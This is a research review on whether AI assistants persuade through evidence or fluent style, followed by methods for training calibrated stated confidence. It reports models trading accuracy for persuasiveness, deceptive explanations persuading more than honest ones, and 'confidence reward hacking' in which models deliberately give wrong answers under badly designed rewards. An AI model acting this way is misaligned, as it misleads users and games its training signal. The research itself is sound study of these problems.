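One view is that assistants persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts and reasons. The largest study supporting it is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist who studies conversations about conspiracy theories, agrees. He says in an MIT Sloan article that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", as long as it addresses what people actually believe.

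The other account holds that much of an assistant's influence comes from fluent, confident presentation. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, interprets the Science study this way in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, attributing AI's influence to "volume and fluency". Quattrociocchi calls the wider problem Epistemia, which *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines as a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". In other words, people accept an answer because it sounds right and don't judge whether it is correct.

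The accounts predict different results when researchers change one thing about an assistant.

| Change to the assistant | Prediction if content does the work | Prediction if style does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence but keep the fluent prose | Influence mostly disappears | Influence mostly remains |
| Keep the evidence but change the tone | Little difference | Clear difference |
| Replace true claims with false ones that sound as good | Less influence, if readers can tell | No difference |

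Both accounts could also be partly right. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) draws on theories of two routes to persuasion. People who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its reasons, while others rely on cues such as fluent language and a confident tone. The balance between style and content would then depend on the reader and the topic.

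### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, one of 19 models tried to persuade a participant to agree with a political position, such as a policy on health care or immigration. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points.

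The models received one of eight instructions at random. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any instruction. Two popular techniques, appealing to the participant's moral values and drawing out the participant's own views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

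The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). They estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested, and 75% when they include only models that had the developers' own training.

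These percentages are easy to misread. To obtain them, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted people's final opinions in three ways: without any information about the condition, with the number of claims typical of the condition, and with the best available prediction of the condition's effect. The share explained is then

(R² with claims − R² without) / (R² with best prediction − R² without)

where R² is the proportion of all variation in opinions that a prediction accounts for. The 44% therefore describes differences between versions of the AI. It does not mean that facts caused 44% of the belief change in a typical conversation.

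In a rough calculation, the number of checkable claims explains much of why some versions persuade more than others, but much less of why an average conversation persuades at all. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims and moved opinions by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the claims would account for 1.7 of those points. The most persuasive versions made 22.5 claims per conversation and moved opinions by 15.9 points. Their 16.9 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. The remaining influence could come from style or from arguments that contain no checkable facts, which are also content.

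The researchers also did not set the number of claims directly. An instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more expert or write longer responses, and either change could contribute to the effect.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

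| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training open models on successful conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The instruction to use facts also lowered the share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o, from 78% under the other instructions to 62%. But the model made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Multiplying these figures gives at least 15 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims per conversation with the instruction, compared with at most 8 accurate and about 2 inaccurate without it.

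The false claims do not seem to have been what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A second analysis used all the conditions and fitted an equation of this form:

opinion change = a + b × all claims + c × inaccurate claims

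An additional accurate claim changes the prediction by b, and an additional inaccurate one by b + c, so c measures how much more a false claim persuades than a true one. The value of c was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments, so false claims showed no advantage over true ones. If c is close to zero, false claims also had no disadvantage, which would mean that participants could not tell them apart from true ones.

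### Why a stream of claims is hard to classify

These results give only qualified support to the content account. Claims are content, whether true or false, but the number of claims can affect readers in the way style does. A participant who meets 25 claims in nine minutes can't check them all. One participant may weigh each claim, while another reading the same message may only notice that there are many and take that as a sign that the case is strong.

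The number of supporting claims is weak evidence when the assistant has been told which side to take. If it can find 25 claims for either side, it is equally likely to produce them whichever side is right. The number then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief. A particular fact may still be good evidence, but the reader has to examine it.

Quattrociocchi argues that the participants responded to the quantity of arguments and not to their quality. The earlier finding that people trust longer explanations more, without getting better at spotting wrong answers, makes this plausible, but the data don't establish it. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the models' claims and measured their accuracy, but didn't rate how well each claim supported the conclusion. They also didn't vary fluency, so the experiments can't show that it contributed.

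An experiment could distinguish participants who weigh an assistant's claims from those who go by the number of claims. It would keep that number the same but replace half of the claims with true but irrelevant facts about the topic. This should reduce the shift in belief among participants who weigh the claims, but not among those who go by the number.

### Conspiracy theories and the removal of evidence

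Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether an assistant's content can change beliefs, because influential accounts hold that people believe them to satisfy psychological needs and so resist contrary evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

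This result doesn't show which part of the conversations was responsible for the effect. *Just the facts* describes a follow-up in which 1,297 people talked with GPT-4 under eight conditions. The effect persisted when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when the AI gave information without trying to persuade, and when it was concise. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

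The clearest evidence for the content account is that the assistant had no detectable effect when it could not use evidence, even though it could still write fluently and try to persuade. The effect persisted in the concise version, which also suggests that long answers were not essential.

The experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions, since each group had only about 160 people if the groups were equal in size. It is therefore stronger evidence against style accounting for most of the effect than against style making a small contribution. Forbidding a model to use facts may also make it worse in other ways. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) raises this objection to a similar experiment on elections, and it applies here too. A model that has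 to avoid evidence might sound evasive or repetitive, in which case its style would also have changed.

Content may also have more influence on beliefs about conspiracy theories than on most other beliefs. There is often a lot of specific evidence against a conspiracy theory that its believers have not seen, whereas people who disagree about a tax or a school policy may already know the main facts.

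### Changing the source and the tone

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, come closest to holding the facts fixed. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject, and GPT-4o argued against it in two rounds of conversation. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to an "expert". In half the conversations, the model used a more human-like tone.

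*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100 and belief in the other ideas by about 6. Neither the label nor the tone made a measurable difference to these results. The label did affect what people thought of their partner, since 45% of those in the "expert" group later described it as human. Boissin concludes that people responded to the content.

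The model worked from the same instructions but wrote each conversation for a particular belief, so the arguments can't have matched word for word. A human-like tone is also only one feature of style, and Boissin and colleagues did not vary how confident the model sounded or how easy its prose was to read. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that hedging reduces an assistant's influence.

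Other work suggests that the source can matter. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in the title of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots work "despite being perceived as AI". *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people led to see a model as biased rated it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations with the stronger version of the message. The lower rating is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a biased source's selection of facts is weaker evidence.

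Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that researchers may credit arguments with effects that depend on how users see the AI. In transcripts from the first conspiracy experiment, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive or too willing to trust official sources. These reactions show why good arguments can fail with some people, but they do not explain why the arguments stopped working for everyone when the AI withheld its evidence.

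To find traits that make people receptive, Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians each hold four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. People who reported larger changes of opinion tended to trust language models more, but also to enjoy effortful thinking more. In *Just the facts*, people with a more open-minded thinking style also changed their beliefs more. If style worked mainly on people who don't think about the arguments, one would expect people with these thinking styles to change less. However, Carrillo and colleagues relied on people's own estimates of how much their opinion had changed, which may be inaccurate.

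### The same advice with more persuasive wording

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, kept an AI's advice the same and varied the explanation that came with it. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations were similar in length.

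People followed the advice more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations (calculated from the reported test statistic). The researchers had predicted that reliance would keep rising as the language became more persuasive, but it seemed to level off and then fall with the most extreme wording. Similarly, in the results for tone, an emphatic answer persuaded no better than a plain one.

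None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because they increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The reasons given in the neutral explanations therefore changed people's behaviour without helping them judge the advice.

The comparison between neutral and persuasive wording is imperfect. With 80 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of up to 0.3 standard deviations. The extreme explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, so they could discover that emphatic explanations were often wrong, which users of an assistant usually can't.

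### Misleading explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn, Groh and Epstein found in *Deceptive explanations by large language models* (2025) that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Marusich and colleagues, who cite the study, add that such explanations can be more persuasive than no explanation.

This result shows that bad content can persuade readers, but it leaves open whether style made that content convincing. A false explanation provides no real evidence, but it still differs from an honest one in content as well as style. A writer who can invent reasons can choose the most convincing ones, while an honest writer has to use the reasons that exist.

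How often an explanation changes people's minds also depends on what they already believe, and a fair comparison of honest and deceptive explanations has to account for this. Suppose 70% of readers already have the right view of a headline, and any explanation wins over a fifth of the people who disagree with it. An honest explanation then changes the minds of 6% of readers, because only 30% disagree with it, while a deceptive one changes the minds of 14%, because 70% do. The deceptive explanation would appear more than twice as powerful, even though both are equally persuasive to those who disagree.

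### Definitive wording in online debates

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) provides evidence on style from arguments between people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly credit replies that change their view. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts and estimated how each feature of a reply was related to success, holding the other features constant. The last column converts each odds ratio into the chance of success for a reply that would otherwise have a 50% chance.

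| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio for human readers | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 59.4% |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 53.6% |
| More words that differ from the original post | 1.15 | 53.4% |
| More definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 51.6% |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (just misses significance) | 51.4% |

Definitive wording had a small but statistically significant association with success. Features that usually come with more content, such as length, links and new vocabulary, had larger associations. This ranking is only approximate, because an odds ratio depends on the size of the change it describes, and including a link is a yes-or-no change while length can vary by any amount.

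The associations may not be causal. People with a strong argument may write at greater length and with more certainty, in which case the argument would explain why longer, more certain writing succeeds. The forum also attracts people who have volunteered to reconsider their views, and they may pay more attention to reasons than most users of an assistant do.

### Comparisons with people and campaign advertisements

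*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The average difference was g = 0.02 in favour of the models (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). One might expect a clearer difference if either facts or fluency gave models a special advantage. Results varied widely between studies, so models may have had an advantage in some settings and a disadvantage in others.

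The human and AI messages differed in both content and style, so an average near zero does not show that either is unimportant. Hölbling and colleagues note that the human messages were typically more vivid and emotional and the AI messages more analytical, so different strengths may have cancelled out. The studies also measured different outcomes: policy support, whether people followed advice, or only how effective they thought a message was. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

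Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The models argued about raising the US minimum wage or about college tuition for immigrants without legal status, and the researchers measured the share of people who ended up on the model's side. On tuition, conversations raised this share by 20 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the 5.9 comes from an earlier experiment whose results the researchers adjusted to match their participants.

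The models outperformed standard campaign advertising, but the reason is uncertain because the amount of content and the format both differed. In the first experiment, the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could respond to objections, while the video ad lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

These experiments also reused the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which was to use facts. The table shows the increase in support, in percentage points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

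| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction gave no overall advantage. Chen, Kalla and Le say its effect depended on the model, with gains for Claude and Grok and losses for GPT. The gains are small compared with their standard errors and could be due to chance. The losses are better supported because they appeared in both experiments.

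This weakens the claim that more facts always mean more persuasion. It does not refute the content account, because newer models may already supply plenty of facts, in which case telling them to add more would have little effect. The two studies also differ in country, number of issues (two compared with 707) and how they measured opinions.

Chen, Kalla and Le also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies. Attitudes did not change more in conversations with more sources and numbers, and they changed less in those with more hedging and discussion of trade-offs. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive association with attitude change. These are correlations, and a chatbot may suggest a petition because the user has started to agree, or discuss trade-offs because the user keeps objecting.

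### Putting the effects on one scale

Some of these results can be expressed in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures from Chen, Kalla and Le come from a five-point scale, so each of its four steps counts as 25 points.

| Comparison | What differed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: instruction to use facts instead of the basic one | Mainly content | 2.3 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: one more checkable claim | Mainly content | 0.3 |
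| Chen, Kalla and Le: rating for sources and numbers one point higher (out of 5) | Mainly content | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Chen, Kalla and Le: rating for hedging and trade-offs one point higher (out of 5) | Style and content | −2.9 |
| Boissin and colleagues: human-like instead of neutral tone | Mainly style | No measurable difference |

For comparison, in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, using plain instead of hedged wording added 5.8 points, and giving more detail added 3.7. Realistic changes to content and to stated confidence each add a few points on this scale, and neither effect is consistently larger.

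Several other comparisons are unsound, even though the numbers look alike:

- The 20 points for frontier models on immigration and the average of 9.4 points in the Science study measure different things. The first is a change in the share of people who support a policy, and the second is a change in the average rating. If ratings were spread around the midpoint with a standard deviation of 25, a rise of 9.4 points would increase the share above the midpoint from 50% to about 65%. An effect of 9 points on one measure can therefore be 15 on the other.
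- The 20% fall in conspiracy belief is a proportion of the starting level, while the 12-point fall is a difference in ratings. For someone who starts at 80, a fall of 20% is 16 points.
- The 12 points are a change from before to after. People chosen for a strong belief tend to give somewhat lower ratings the second time even if nothing has happened, which a comparison with a control group would remove.
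- The g of 0.02 compares models with human persuaders, who also change minds. It does not mean that the models had almost no effect.
- The increase in reliance found by Marusich and colleagues concerns whether people followed advice, which they can do without believing it.

Even with perfect measurements, no one could divide an assistant's influence into a percentage for content and a percentage for style. Suppose an answer shifts users' beliefs by 10 points when it gives evidence in plain prose, by 6 when it hedges the same evidence, and by 0 when it gives no evidence. Removing the evidence reduces the effect by 10 points and adding the hedge reduces it by 4, so the two reductions add up to more than the whole effect. This happens because the hedge matters only when there is evidence for it to weaken. For the same reason, the finding that information density explains 44% of the variation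 does not mean that style explains the other 56%.

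## Training assistants to state calibrated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest style feature covered so far to improve by training, because a factual answer is either right or wrong, so a developer can score the confidence stated with it. The developer still has to decide what that confidence should match. The table gives three possible targets for a model's answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

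| Target | What success looks like in this case |
|---|---|
| Number: the stated number matches accuracy | The model states 60%, and 60% of such answers are right |
| Wording: the words match model confidence | The model assigns 60% internally and uses a phrase that means 60% |
| Belief: the reader's belief matches the truth | The reader becomes 60% sure, and is right 60% of the time when that sure |

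### Matching the number to accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn a high reward more likely. Developers who train models to reason usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state its confidence and subtracted the Brier score:

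reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and q is the stated confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average rewards are:

- stating 0.6: 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × (−0.36) = 0.36
- stating 0.95: 0.6 × 0.9975 + 0.4 × (−0.9025) = 0.24

A reward for correctness alone pays 0.6 on average either way, so it gives the model no reason to prefer the honest number.

The combined reward also has to encourage correct answers. If the model states its true chance of success p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward favors both correct answers and calibrated confidence.

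They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. The table compares this training with alternatives on HotpotQA and on six other question sets that the model had not trained on.

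| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: discrimination | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
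| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When trained only for correctness, the model stated nearly full confidence in every answer, so its calibration error equalled its share of wrong answers. Adding the Brier score to the training objective removed almost all of this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the error fell by more than half to 0.21, which is still large for a user who wants to rely on the model's stated confidence.

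The new reward had less of an advantage in mathematics. It cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the second model had the same error and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67).

The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Nobody tested how people respond to these numbers.

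### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Reducing the reward to the Brier penalty alone can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. An answer with an honest stated confidence of 60% then loses 0.24 on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 loses nothing.

The reward for correctness removes this incentive only if it is large enough. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, an honest answer scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model would score higher on hard questions by giving an absurd answer. The logarithmic penalty, another common scoring rule, has a similar problem. With this penalty, an honest 60% answer scores about −0.07 on average, and the absurd answer scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

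Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues had tried rewards that allow it but found no concrete evidence of it in realistic data. Tan and colleagues found that models did selectively sacrifice some questions in such data under these rewards. They also derived conditions for rewards, and rewards that met them resisted the behaviour.

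Their conditions have an intuitive interpretation that builds on Kalai and co-authors' proposal for grading tests. In a quiz with threshold t, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t / (1 − t). Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Stating a confidence of c is like answering in every quiz with a threshold below c and saying "I don't know" in the rest. Averaging the scores over all thresholds with a weight of 2(1 − t) gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

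Other weights also give valid rewards, but they differ in which mistakes they penalize most. With equal weight on every threshold, an answer given with confidence c scores c if it is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, overstating confidence by 35 points lowers the average reward by 0.48, while understating it by 35 points lowers it by 0.10. Under the Brier-based reward, either mistake lowers the average by 0.12.

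Training is imperfect in practice, so differences between rewards affect how confident a model becomes. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with heavier penalties for overstatement tended to be less confident than those trained with lighter ones. A developer can therefore choose to err in the safer direction, which for medical questions would often be understatement.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another successor, DCPO. Its designers argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration can push a model in opposite directions, so DCPO trains the text of the reasoning and the text of the confidence statement separately. According to the paper, this improves calibration while preserving the gains in accuracy.

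### Matching the wording to model confidence

Users seldom ask for a probability, so several methods train assistants to express confidence in ordinary phrases. These methods need a way to convert hedges to probabilities, and the simplest is a fixed list. One list, drawn from a 1990 study of how people interpret such phrases, puts "possible" at 30%, "good chance" at 65%, "likely" and "probable" at 75%, and "almost certain" at 95%. A list can't handle a sentence with two hedges or a phrase it doesn't contain. The program that Tao and colleagues trained on human ratings avoids these problems by scoring whole sentences.

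Tao and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge without being asked. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model each of 200 difficult questions ten times and measure how far its answers agree in meaning.
2. Convert the agreement into one of five levels of certainty.
3. Have stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write sentences that express the right answer at that level.
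4. Train the model on the resulting 8,000 pairs of questions and sentences.

The 200 questions came from SimpleQA. The table shows results on the rest of that set and on NQ-Open, an easier set not used in training.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open: calibration error | NQ-Open: discrimination | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain prompt | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
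| Original, told to hedge when unsure | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| After training, plain prompt | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Training worked well on NQ-Open, where the original model's wording had given no indication of whether its answers were accurate. On SimpleQA, training helped less than telling the original model to hedge.

Part of the reason may be that the wording had to match the agreement between repeated answers, which measures a model's confidence rather than its accuracy. A model that makes the same mistake ten times will look certain. On SimpleQA, this measure had a calibration error of 0.49 for Qwen3-8B, so even wording that matched it perfectly would have been badly calibrated.

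A newer method from an overlapping team, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), also allows for disagreement between readers by representing a sentence's confidence as the spread of probabilities they might assign to it. The method edits the model's answers without changing the model. It estimates how sure an answer sounds, then corrects the average of that estimate using a record of right and wrong answers. Next, it looks up hedges whose average and spread come closest to the corrected estimate, and another model rewrites the answer with them.

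The correction is logit(new) = w × logit(old) + b, where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)) and the record determines w and b. For example, if w were 0.5 and b were −0.5, an answer that sounds 95% sure should instead sound 73% sure.

Across five open models and three sets of questions, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58%. It also reduced a second error measure by up to 66%. This measure estimates how much readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning the truth, and it gives more weight to a confident mistake when readers agree that the sentence sounds confident. Both of these best results came from questions similar to those used to set the correction.

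The "readers" who rated the hedges were language models, so the spread measures disagreement among models, which may be much narrower than disagreement among people. A panel of similar models may not include any that put "likely" below 10%, as some avalanche-forecast users did.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

Under the belief target, a model is scored on what readers conclude from its text rather than on what its phrases mean. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They train a model to write whole paragraphs that meet this standard.

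The researchers had a language model turn trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on the topic. In the first of two training stages, Llama 2 7B wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2 then summarised each group of eight in a single paragraph, stating its confidence in each claim based on how many of the eight made it. If most of them named one band and a few named another, the summary would give the first a high probability and the second a low one. Training on these summaries taught Llama to state confidence in its own writing.

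The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer the original trivia question, which the writer had not seen in that form. The reader listed the possible answers mentioned in the paragraph and gave each a probability. The main part of the reward was

reward = ln(probability the reader gave to the true answer)

Suppose a model's information supports diagnosis A at 60%, B at 30% and C at 10%. A paragraph that leads the reader to these probabilities scores −0.90 on average. One that leads the reader to 95%, 4% and 1% scores −1.46, so the model scores higher by conveying its uncertainty.

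This reward is also logarithmic, but it doesn't encourage deliberate errors as the logarithmic penalty above can. That penalty scores the model's confidence only against whether its own answer was right, so a model can avoid the penalty by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Under this reward, an absurd answer would get the worst possible score because the reader would assign no probability to the true answer.

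Band and colleagues tested the method with human readers on 1,008 trivia questions. The comparison model was a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained to be factually correct but not to express confidence.

| Model | Accuracy of readers' top answer | Readers' calibration error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual correctness | 59.6% | 0.40 (0.37 to 0.43) |
| After the first stage (summaries) | 57.4% | 0.16 (0.14 to 0.19) |
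| After both stages | 60.1% | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which uses no reader. The second stage added a smaller gain, and the intervals for the two stages overlap slightly. The second stage's contribution was clearer with simulated readers. On school and college science questions, the error was 0.44 for the comparison model, 0.31 after the first stage and 0.21 after both.

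The comparison model was also easy to beat. It almost never expressed doubt, and readers believed its claims, so their error equaled its share of wrong answers. The experiment is valuable because it shows that readers can use stated probabilities, but it doesn't compare this method with simpler ways of adding them.

The readers were also unusual. Band and colleagues told them to interpret the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. Of 117 applicants, 15 passed two rounds of tests, and the researchers later dropped five whose judgements often disagreed with Claude's. This screening probably removed some careless workers, but it also favoured people who read the way the simulated reader does. Even so, the correlation between human and simulated confidence was only 0.63 for the fully trained model.

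### Training against a simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, use a simpler measure of belief, which is whether a listener accepts or rejects an answer. They had Mistral-7B write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of Mistral acted as the listener. The researchers deleted the answer itself from each response, so that the listener had to judge how confident the rest sounded. They then ranked the four possible outcomes:

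- best: a right answer accepted, or a wrong answer rejected
- worse: a right answer rejected
- worst: a wrong answer accepted

They built about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses from these rankings and trained the model to make the better one in each pair more likely. Anything the listener responds to, including tone and detail, can signal confidence, so this method covers more aspects of style than a list of hedges does.

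In the human test, five people accepted or rejected answers from the original and trained models. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the participants knew.

| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

Training nearly halved the number of wrong answers that people accepted and hardly changed their acceptance of right ones. Unlike the researchers in some of the earlier experiments, the model had to decide when to hedge without knowing the correct answers. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were five participants and fewer than 80 answers per model.

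Some of the gain probably came from the model declining to answer more often. In the automatic tests, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 1% to 25%. Most of these abstentions were useful, because the model tended to abstain where the original model had been wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Training for correctness alone raised the share of truthful answers to only 39%.

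The trained model also learned to sound more authoritative when it was right. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December, stated 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone off-putting.

### When a calibrated speaker misleads

A model can meet some of these targets and miss others. Suppose it says "probably" when it is 60% confident, and those answers are right 60% of the time, but readers take the word to mean 75%. The model's wording matches its confidence, and its confidence matches its accuracy, but its readers are overconfident by 15 points. A reader who checks any answer they think is less than 70% likely to be right would not check these, though they would if they knew the model's estimate.

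A mapping based on readers' interpretations corrects this for the average reader, but not for everyone, because people disagree about what a hedge means. Tao and colleagues note that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%. Developers also can't translate one mapping into every language. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied more heavily on hedged answers in Japanese, so a Japanese assistant may need stronger hedges to produce the same caution.

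Stating confidence as a number avoids these differences, and many of the confidence statements in Band and colleagues' paragraphs were percentages. This made their text easier to interpret, but their human test therefore provides little evidence of how well the method works with ordinary hedges.

The belief target seems the most relevant because users' beliefs affect their decisions, but it can conflict with honesty. If readers subtract 20 points from any percentage an assistant gives, an assistant trained only to make their beliefs calibrated would learn to state 80% when its answers are right 60% of the time. Those readers would be calibrated on average, but the stated percentages would be false and would mislead anyone who took them literally.

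The targets therefore work best together. Numbers should match accuracy for all users, because they have a fixed meaning and anyone can check them against a record. Words have no fixed probability, so developers can adapt them to their readers and test them by checking what readers believe. If readers misinterpret a phrase, the developer should change or explain it and leave the number unchanged.

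### Long answers and opinions

A single confidence score does not suit an answer with many claims. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, an assistant can accurately say "I'm 90% sure" of each one, but the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

Band and colleagues' reward covers only the claims that bear on the trivia question behind each paragraph. To test calibration on other claims, they had their models write 500 short biographies, a task outside the training, and checked each claim automatically. The model trained with their reward had a calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.60 for the model trained for factual correctness. Calibration therefore carried over to some extent, but an error of 0.27 is still high.

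The share of accurate claims also rose, from 40% to 47%, partly because the calibrated model made vaguer claims. In its biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gives 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and is "certain" only that he had a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars. A model can improve its calibration by making claims that are hard to get wrong, and a scoring rule that ignores how informative a claim is won't discourage this.

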